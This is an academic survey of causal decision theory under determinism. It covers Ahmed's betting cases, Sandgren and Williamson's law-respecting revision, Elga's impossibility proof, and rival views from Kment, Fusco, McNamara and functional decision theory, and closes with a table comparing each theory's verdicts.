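Other causal decision theorists defend CDT by denying that cases like Betting on the Past are decisions. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both actions are open. Sandgren and Williamson object that this would apply to every choice a determinist makes, since under determinism the past and the laws always amount to an infallible predictor. Compatibilists, who think that free choice and determinism can coexist, already reject this view of options.

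James Joyce gives a more careful version in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He holds that whether you face a decision depends on how the problem divides up the possibilities. If each state entails a particular act, working through the problem is "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". When you decide whether to take an umbrella, you can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts open. No such states are available in Betting on the Past, because the payoffs depend on a proposition that settles what you will do.

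Sandgren and Williamson find it odd that caring about such a proposition could turn a decision into something else. They also point out that people in these cases can need different advice. Suppose P determines that you take A2, while Q and R each determine that you take A1. A1 pays 0 under P, −100 under Q and 200 under R. A2 pays 100 under P and 0 under Q or R. Barbara is practically certain of Q and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems that Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1, as SDT recommends. Joyce's view gives no advice in either case.

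Their most effective reply is a case called Partial Determination, in which each hypothesis rules out just one of three acts.

| | P (rules out A1) | Q (rules out A2) | R (rules out A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain open whichever hypothesis is true, so even Sobel and Joyce should agree that you have a choice. But CDT wrongly favours A1. If you give each hypothesis a credence of 1/3, CDT values A1 at about 33 and the other acts at about 7 each, although A1 can pay 100 only when the laws forbid you to take it. SDT gives A1 a score of 0 and the others 10 each, so you may take either A2 or A3. It doesn't help to say that you really face a choice between only two acts, because you have to choose before you learn which hypothesis is true, and therefore which two acts they are.

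Kment adds an objection to Joyce's view that agents who are unsure about determinism should assess their options on the assumption that the past and the laws leave the choice open. Imagine that you are almost certain of determinism and must bet for or against it. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. On Joyce's approach, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true, even though you are almost certain that it is, and bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

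### Schwarz's doubts about the bet

All of this assumes that A2 is the right choice in Betting on the Past. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred it, including the causal decision theorists. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a 2021 post, Schwarz tentatively disagrees. He imagines that you enjoy raising your hand, but badly want the state of the world 10,000 years ago to have been one that, given a certain system of laws, entails that you will lower your hand. He compares this ancient state to a prediction in Newcomb's problem. It would be good news if it had been the state you want, but you have no control over that, so you may as well raise your hand. So far as Schwarz has an intuition about the case, it is the opposite of Ahmed's.

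Schwarz also suspects that Ahmed's presentation makes A2 look better than it is. Ahmed first describes P as the proposition that the past is such as to cause you to lower your hand. You arguably control whether this is true, because if you had raised your hand, the past would not have been such as to cause you to lower it. On this description, according to CDT itself, you should lower your hand.

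Ahmed's more precise wording mentions the laws of "the actual world", and Schwarz thinks this phrase is ambiguous too. He compares it to a bet that everything is just as it actually is, which sounds impossible to lose. But if "actually" refers to this world even when we talk about others, the proposition is false in any world where you choose differently, and CDT then seems to advise you to bet against a logical truth. Readers who judge that you should take A2 may be thinking of the bet that is impossible to lose, while CDT is assessing the bet on this second reading.

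How the bet is settled raises a further problem. Ahmed suggests that the bookie could watch your hand, since its position reveals whether P is true. But then the payoff depends on what you do, not on the past, so under CDT you should again lower your hand.

These points weaken the appeal to what people say in pubs, but they don't remove the sure loss. If determinism is true and the bookie settled the bet by examining the remote past, everyone who took A1 would still lose $1. The clarified case is like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is certain to be right, and people who favour two-boxing there may well side with Schwarz. Sandgren and Williamson call those who would take Simone's bet "die-hard causalists". They ask how such a bet could fail to be wishful, but add that if the die-hards are right, determinism poses no threat to CDT in these cases. Schwarz himself is tempted to conclude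 instead that there is no fact of the matter about what you should do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the relevant suppositions are undefined.

### How sure must you be?

So far, you have been certain what the laws determine. Sandgren and Williamson also consider a version of Betting on the Past in which you are only 99% confident that P determines that you take A2, and 99% confident that P's falsity determines that you take A1. They describe three possible standards for setting an outcome aside but do not choose among them.

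The strictest standard excludes an outcome only if you are certain that it would violate the laws. Since you are not certain, you keep all four outcomes and take A1. Sandgren and Williamson defend this standard on the grounds that even a tiny loss of confidence can separate an outcome you regard as impossible from one you regard as merely unlikely. But the standard greatly reduces what SDT achieves. As Kment notes, Ahmed stipulated only that you are highly confident of determinism, so SDT now gives the same advice as CDT in Ahmed's original case.

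A threshold of, say, 0.98 would let you take A2, but a tiny change in confidence could then reverse the advice. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the threshold may be vague. That makes two-boxing less secure. They say that if you are 98% confident that winning big by two-boxing would violate the laws, it may be indeterminate whether you should do it. The remaining option is to set aside whatever you know would violate the laws. The advice then depends on what counts as knowledge, which may vary with the stakes and with how you came by your beliefs.

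None of these standards helps when the laws are chancy. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a proposition Q about the distant past that, given the laws, is 20% likely to be true if you take A1 and 80% likely if you take A2. A1 wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while A2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. A1 pays $2 more whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it, even though people who take A1 lose 20 cents on average and people who take A2 gain 20 cents. No outcome breaks a law, so SDT sets none aside and also recommends A1. Sandgren and Williamson leave chancy laws for future work.

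### Two-boxing and Kment's coin

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) agrees that SDT deals with Ahmed's counterexamples and lets determinists deliberate. He doubts that it can also recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, which he regards as the whole point of CDT.

SDT's formula partly supports this doubt. Suppose you know that the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Then taking one box and finding it empty would violate the laws, and so would taking both and finding the million. One-boxing scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so SDT recommends one-boxing. Lewis and Sobel defended two-boxing even against a predictor who is certain to be right.

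The ordinary, 99% accurate predictor raises a similar difficulty. Suppose you are certain of determinism, and you divide the possibilities by what the past and the laws determine you to do as well as by what is in the box. When you assess one-boxing, you set aside every hypothesis on which you are determined to take both boxes. On the remaining hypotheses, the million is 99% likely to be there, so one-boxing scores $990,000. By the same reasoning, two-boxing scores $11,000, and both values match those EDT assigns.

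Sandgren and Williamson block this calculation with a rule that a dependency hypothesis may contain only what is needed to specify which outcome each act would bring about. The contents of the box are enough for that. But the rule makes SDT sensitive to trivial changes in the payoffs. If the problem also gives you one cent when the past and the laws determine that you take both boxes, the finer hypotheses are needed, and SDT switches to one-boxing.

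Kment's case Past-Bet3 challenges the same rule from the opposite direction. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. Let P₁ be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that you will not raise your arm. Raising your arm wins $1 if P₁ is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P₁ is true and the coin landed tails. You are certain that determinism is true, and the outcome of the coin toss is independent of P₁ and of what you do.

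Let p be your credence in P₁. CDT values raising your arm at p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.4, and keeping it down at 0.6p. Kment argues that SDT has to agree. Whichever you do, the laws allow you to win or lose, because the coin could have landed either way, so SDT has no outcome to set aside. Neither repair changes these values. Yet if you raise your arm, P₁ is false and you can win only with heads, which has probability 0.4. If you keep it down, P₁ is true and you win with tails, which has probability 0.6. Kment's own theory values the two options at 0.4 and 0.6, so it recommends keeping your arm down.

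Kment's calculation sets aside outcomes, such as winning $1, whereas SDT's official formula sets aside combinations of an act and a dependency hypothesis. This changes the numbers but not the verdict. Only three hypotheses are needed to say what each act would bring about:

| Hypothesis | Raise your arm | Keep it down | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ is true and the coin landed tails | Win | Win | 0.6p |
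| The coin landed heads | Win | Lose | 0.4 |
| P₁ is false and the coin landed tails | Lose | Lose | 0.6(1 − p) |

The laws rule out raising your arm under the top hypothesis and keeping it down under the bottom one. Without those combinations, raising your arm scores 0.4/(1 − 0.6p) and keeping it down scores 0.6p/(0.4 + 0.6p). Raising your arm scores higher for every value of p. If p is 0.5, for example, the scores are about 0.57 and 0.43.

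SDT goes wrong here because "the coin landed heads" covers both cases where P₁ is true and cases where it is false. If you split that hypothesis in two, SDT gives 0.4 for raising your arm and 0.6 for keeping it down, as Kment recommends. But splitting hypotheses by what the past and the laws determine also led SDT to one-boxing, so the rule that protects two-boxing also gives the wrong answer about the coin.

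Kment also objects that the theory lacks unity, since it answers Betting on the Laws with one revision and Betting on the Past with another. Williamson and Sandgren regard the separation as a merit. They say that how to keep the laws fixed when you imagine acting otherwise is a separate question from how to avoid betting on what you know to be impossible.

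## How the proposal compares with evidential, functional and other theories

Kment's complaint about unity raises the question of whether a single theory could give causal decision theorists every answer they want, and Elga proves that no theory of the usual form can.

The proof uses two decisions. In each, you either raise your hand or keep it down, and your credence in a deterministic system of laws L is above 1/2. In the first, Betting on the Laws, raising your hand endorses L and keeping it down denies L. In the second, Newcomb on the Past, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand now. You badly want H to be true (worth M to you) and slightly prefer to keep your hand down (worth T). Keeping it down gets you T more whether or not H is true, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem gets you an extra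 $1,000.

Elga shows that three claims conflict:

1. *Bet.* In Betting on the Laws, you should endorse L.
2. *Two-box.* In Newcomb on the Past, you should keep your hand down.
3. *Suppositional.* Some theory gives both answers by valuing each act at its expected value on the supposition that you do it.

Supposing an act can mean applying any rule that turns your credences into new ones on which you are certain to perform it. EDT uses credences conditional on the act, and CDT uses counterfactuals or a fixed set of dependency hypotheses, so the third claim covers nearly all the standard theories. Whatever the rule, write the new credences as follows:

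| Supposition | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| You keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If L is true and you raise your hand, then L and the state of the world in 1900 together entailed that you would, so H is true. If you keep your hand down, H and L cannot both be true.

Endorsing L wins with probability a, and denying it wins with probability d + f. *Bet* therefore requires

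d + f < a.

In Newcomb on the Past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T, since d + e + f = 1. *Two-box* requires M(a + b − d) < T, however small T is compared with M, and that is possible only if

a + b ≤ d.

Together these give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f would have to be negative, which is impossible because b and f are probabilities.

Elga also explains the conflict more directly. If you hold both H and L fixed, supposing either act leaves your credence in each unchanged. Then a + b = d, because both equal your credence in H, and a = e, because both equal your credence in L. Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives 2a + b + f = 1. Your credence in L is therefore at most 1/2, so you cannot hold both fixed if you think L is more likely than not.

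### What Williamson and Sandgren give up

Allowing impossible worlds removes the zeros from the table. If you can suppose that H and L both hold and that you keep your hand down anyway, the algebra no longer works. Elga therefore counts this repair as a rejection of *Suppositional*, and says the same of the repair that uses L@. Someone who adopts L@ and denies that a bet on plain L is a decision also rejects *Bet*, at least for that bet.

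SDT rejects *Two-box*. If you are certain of L, you set aside the outcome where H is true but you keep your hand down, and the outcome where H is false but you raise it. Raising your hand then scores M and keeping it down scores T, so you should raise it whenever M is larger than T.

Either repair alone escapes Elga's contradiction, so the proof is no reason for Williamson and Sandgren to reject *Two-box* as well. They reject it because of the sure loss in Betting on the Past. If you are merely confident of L and use the strictest standard for excluding outcomes, SDT excludes none in Newcomb on the Past. If impossible worlds are also allowed, you then endorse L and keep your hand down, which is what Elga wanted from a causal theory.

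There are other responses. Elga mentions that Adam Bales is sympathetic to the idea that your choice does influence the laws, if laws only summarize what happens. On Dorr's view, you can reject *Two-box* because the past would have been different if you had acted differently. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory scores acts by how they compare with a benchmark in each state of the world. It is not suppositional and can satisfy both *Bet* and *Two-box*, but it faces its own counterexamples.

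### Evidential decision theory and a bet on everything at once

EDT also rejects *Two-box*, and it handles Ahmed's bets without revision. In Betting on the Laws, the expected value of endorsing L is your credence in L given that you endorse it, so you should endorse L as long as your answer is no evidence about it. Once the physicist discovers that L would rule out your endorsing it, that credence is 0 and you should deny L, as under SDT. EDT also favours the sure gain in Betting on the Past. Its single formula therefore gives the results that Williamson and Sandgren need two revisions to get, but it has the drawback of recommending one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

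But in *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz describes a bet that seems to be a problem for EDT too. Let P be the proposition that the physical state of the early universe, together with L, entails that you will lower your arm. You have strong independent evidence for L and for P. Lowering your arm signals that you accept the conjunction of L and P, raising it signals that you reject the conjunction, and you care only about signalling truly. Schwarz's intuition is that you should accept.

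Raising your arm rejects the conjunction of L and P. If you raise it, L and P cannot both be true, so your signal must be correct. If you lower it, L may still be false, and then your signal is wrong. Suppose your credence is 0.98 that L and P are both true, 0.01 that L is true and P false, and 0.01 that L is false, and that if L is false you are equally likely to raise or lower your arm. If a correct signal is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, EDT values raising your arm at 1 and lowering it at 0.98/0.985, or about 0.995. According to EDT, you should therefore reject a conjunction you are 98% sure of. Any theory that evaluates an act only by the possible worlds where you perform it has the same implication, because none of those worlds contains a false rejection.

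Schwarz considers giving up that way of valuing acts. In Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, a state and an act together determine an outcome, and "L and P" can serve as a state even though it rules out one of the acts. Raising your arm in that state counts as signalling falsely, so you should lower it. Schwarz adds that we would still have to explain why an impossible combination should have a false signal as its outcome. The impossible-worlds repair offers an explanation if the nearest world where you raise your arm contains the conjunction of L and P. Raising your arm is then worth 0.02 and lowering it 0.98.

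SDT reverses this verdict. The following calculation is not Sandgren and Williamson's, since they do not discuss the case. The dependency hypotheses are "L and P are both true" and "they are not both true". Raising your arm under the first would certainly violate the laws, so even the strictest standard excludes that outcome, and raising your arm scores 1. Lowering your arm under the second might be lawful, since L may be false, so both outcomes of lowering it count, and it scores 0.98. Dividing the second hypothesis according to whether L is true would raise that score to 0.98/0.99, still less than 1. SDT therefore gives the same verdict as EDT as long as you have any doubt about L.

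This advice is much easier to defend than CDT's advice to deny L, because nobody who raises their arm will ever signal falsely. It also fits what Williamson and Sandgren say about the physicist's discovery, where they are happy for you to deny a theory you are almost sure of. But the case puts an odd constraint on your beliefs. Since L and P together entail that you lower your arm, you can be 98% sure of their conjunction only if you are at least 98% sure that you will lower it. If you knew that you would follow EDT or SDT, you would expect to raise it, so you could not be that confident of the conjunction.

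### Functional decision theory

The comparison with functional decision theory (FDT) is this report's own, since Williamson and Sandgren do not mention that theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Several things may compute the same function, for instance you and a predictor's model of you, and they would all produce the same output.

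FDT is one of the logical decision theories, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* begins with a voting example. Suppose you stay home and Kang loses to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. Your vote would have raised Kang's total only to 50,221, so on a causal analysis it would have made practically no difference. Under FDT, you would also count the people who decide whether to vote by the same reasoning as you. If more than 613 of Kang's supporters stayed home for your reasons, Kang would have won had that reasoning led them to vote.

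FDT and the impossible-worlds repair both ask what would follow from an impossibility. Williamson and Sandgren imagine that you do something that the past and the laws together rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a function returns a different value from the one it actually returns, which is like imagining that 27 × 4 is 131.

Under the impossible-worlds repair, supposing a different choice in Newcomb's problem changes only your act and its effects. The past, including yesterday's prediction, stays as it was, so you should take both boxes. Under functional decision theory, the prediction changes too, because the predictor worked it out from the function whose output you are varying. You should therefore take one box, as under evidential decision theory.

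FDT and EDT disagree when a correlation has a source other than your decision procedure. If a gene caused both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, smoking would be evidence that you will get cancer, so on a simple application of EDT you should abstain. FDT, like CDT, would allow you to smoke, because the gene does not depend on the output of your decision procedure. FDT and CDT disagree about a case in Schwarz's post, in which your twin faced a similar choice yesterday and what you do now is evidence of what they did. Schwarz assumes that you should hold the twin's act fixed, but FDT implies that you should not if the twin decided by the same procedure as you.

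Law-abiding causal decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) both rely on an unfinished account of impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general theory of what would be true if a function had a different output. Williamson and Sandgren do not give a precise similarity ranking, but they need less from one because they can hold the past and the laws fixed and follow the effects of a single act. FDT also needs an account of which other mathematical facts would change and which events elsewhere depend on the same function.

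Under deterministic laws, what a past state entails about your act depends partly on what your decision procedure does in the situation that state leads to. The definition of functional decision theory (FDT) does not settle what else would have been different if the procedure had a different output. The same state might have entailed a different act, or the state or the laws might have been different. In Ahmed's Betting on the Past, these answers can lead to different bets.

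### Kment's mixture of EDT and CDT

Kment starts from a principle called Fixity: if you are certain that your decision does not causally affect some fact, you should go on believing it when you suppose that you perform any of your acts. Unaffected facts include the laws and, barring backwards causation, the whole past. CDT breaks this rule when it has you imagine small miracles. Kment does without impossible worlds by evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. Write ♦A for this assumption and Det<sub>A</sub> for the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether you do A. In the cases Kment considers, the value of A is then

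U(A) = Cr(Det<sub>A</sub> | ♦A) · EV(A | Det<sub>A</sub>) + Cr(¬Det<sub>A</sub> | ♦A) · ECV(A | ¬Det<sub>A</sub>),

where EV is the value EDT assigns and ECV is the value counterfactual CDT assigns. If you are certain that your act is predetermined, you should follow EDT. If you are certain that it isn't, you should follow CDT.

The proposal gives the sensible answer in Betting on the Past. It also does so in Betting on the Laws, provided your credence in L stays the same when you assume that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts. In Newcomb's problem, its advice depends on your view of determinism. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and you think the million is as likely to be there as not. If you are certain that nothing settles your choice in advance, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you are certain that something does, one-boxing is worth $990,000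 and two-boxing $11,000.

Kment discusses the objection that this change is too abrupt. The values would stay at $500,000 and $501,000 even as you became certain that the past and the laws make one of your acts 99% likely, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, and would change only when you came to believe in full determination. Kment replies that your credence in the million, given that one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts, jumps from 0.5 to 0.99 at the same point, so the jump in the values is unsurprising.

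With the same figures, the formula also recommends two-boxing only if you are nearly certain that your choice isn't predetermined. Suppose your credence that the past and the laws settle your choice is q, and you are equally likely to take one box or two whether or not they do. The weight on the evidential value of each act is then 0.5q/(1 − 0.5q). The formula favors one-boxing once q exceeds about 0.002, because EDT's preference for one box is worth $979,000 and CDT's preference for two is worth only $1,000. SDT preserves two-boxing much better, though only with the help of its rule about how finely to divide dependency hypotheses.

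Kment's theory can also recommend betting against the laws. In a case called Law-Bet3, you know that exactly one of three statements is true:

- Q₁ (credence 0.6): L is true, and L and yesterday's state of the universe guarantee that you will deny L.
- Q₂ (credence 0.1): L is true, and L and yesterday's state guarantee that you will assert L.
- Q₃ (credence 0.3): L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and the chance that you will assert L is 1/7.

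Asserting L is incompatible with Q₁, so its value is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. Denying L is incompatible with Q₂, so its value is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. Kment accepts that you should deny L, although you are 70% sure it is true. This is an uncomfortable result for a theory meant to answer Ahmed's objection, because your answer in this case is no evidence about L. About 70% of people in your position who assert L will be right, compared with about 30% of those who deny it. EDT therefore favours asserting L, and so does SDT if the dependency hypotheses are just L and not-L.

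### Laws as predictors

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) defends CDT by questioning a different part of Elga's proof, the assumption that you evaluate both decisions with the same credences. Fusco treats the laws as a very reliable predictor of what you will do. As you become more confident that you will perform an act, you become more confident that the laws predicted it, and this can change what each act is worth. The prizes affect what you expect to do, so if two decisions offer different prizes, you can start both with the same credences and end with different ones.

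Fusco illustrates this with a choice between staying in Hoboken, New Jersey, and taking a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. You begin 75% confident that you will stay and that she predicted it. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As you settle on staying, you grow surer that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better. In a second decision, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus whatever she predicted. This is a Newcomb problem, and CDT recommends going. So the same starting credences lead you to stay in one case and go in the other, even though no single set of final credences would support both choices.

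Fusco treats facing both decisions at once as a new problem with new payoffs. Staying gets you $30 if both predictors expected you to stay and nothing if they expected you to go, while going gets you $25 or $20. Neither act is better in both cases, so a causal decision theorist can recommend either and still accept the argument for two-boxing.

This weakens the step from Elga's algebra to the conclusion that CDT must fail in one of the two cases. It does not by itself explain how to suppose that you deny L while keeping the past and the laws fixed. Elga's other argument applies to one set of credences at a time, and it rules out such a supposition whenever your credence in L is above 1/2, whether at the beginning or the end of deliberation. If CDT relies on Lewis's small miracles, a change in what you expect to do cannot rescue it either, because CDT then favors denying L however likely you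 think you are to endorse it.

### Letting the context decide

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, keeps possible worlds but changes which count as most similar. In an example McNamara takes from Dorr, Frank has spent a career defending a true deterministic law, L, and is debating with Nancy, who thinks L has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, L would have been false and Frank's career would have been devoted to a mistake. That seems plainly wrong in a conversation about whether L is true. McNamara concludes that the question at issue helps determine what we hold fixed.

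In a decision, the question is roughly how the outcomes you care about depend on what you do. Its possible answers must be causally independent of your acts and compatible with every act. In Betting on the Laws, the natural question is whether L is true. The most similar world where you act differently must then agree with ours about L, so you should endorse L. This gives the same L-partition that Williamson and Sandgren use, but without impossible worlds, because the past can vary when the question isn't about it.

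Betting on the Past is harder because it raises two questions. The first is whether H is true, where H is now the proposition about the past on which you are betting. A1 pays more either way. The second is which of three possibilities holds: "L is true", "L is false and H is true" or "L is false and H is false". If L is true, A2 is sure to win and A1 is sure to lose, and since you are almost certain of L, you should take A2. McNamara cannot combine the two questions, because some of the resulting answers would rule out one of your acts. The theory therefore needs a further method for cases where the context leaves similarity indeterminate, and McNamara uses this method to defend A2. Elga had suggested an approach of this kind and foresaw the difficulty of choosing the right supposition when a decision mixes a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

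### The verdicts compared

The table assumes the usual 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem. In Betting on the Past, it assumes certainty about what the past and the laws determine. Schwarz gives EDT's verdict on the bet on both L and P. The other verdicts in that column follow from each theory's rule.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Betting on the Laws | Betting on the Past | Schwarz's bet on L and P |
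|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with small miracles | Two boxes | Deny L | A1 | Reject |
| CDT with impossible worlds | Two boxes | Endorse L | A1 | Accept, if the conjunction is held fixed |
| SDT with impossible worlds | Two boxes | Endorse L | A2 | Reject |
| EDT | One box | Endorse L | A2 | Reject |
| Kment's theory | Usually one box | Endorse L | A2 | Reject |
| McNamara's theory | Two boxes | Endorse L | A2 | Reject |
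| FDT | One box | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

SDT with impossible worlds and McNamara's theory agree in every column, so these cases give no reason to prefer one to the other. Choosing between them requires deciding whether it is worse to admit impossible worlds and a separate rule for setting outcomes aside, or to let the advice depend on which questions a decision raises. Betting on History doesn't favor either theory, because McNamara can treat "Is H true?" as the question there and let the laws vary instead, which gives the answer Williamson and Sandgren wanted.
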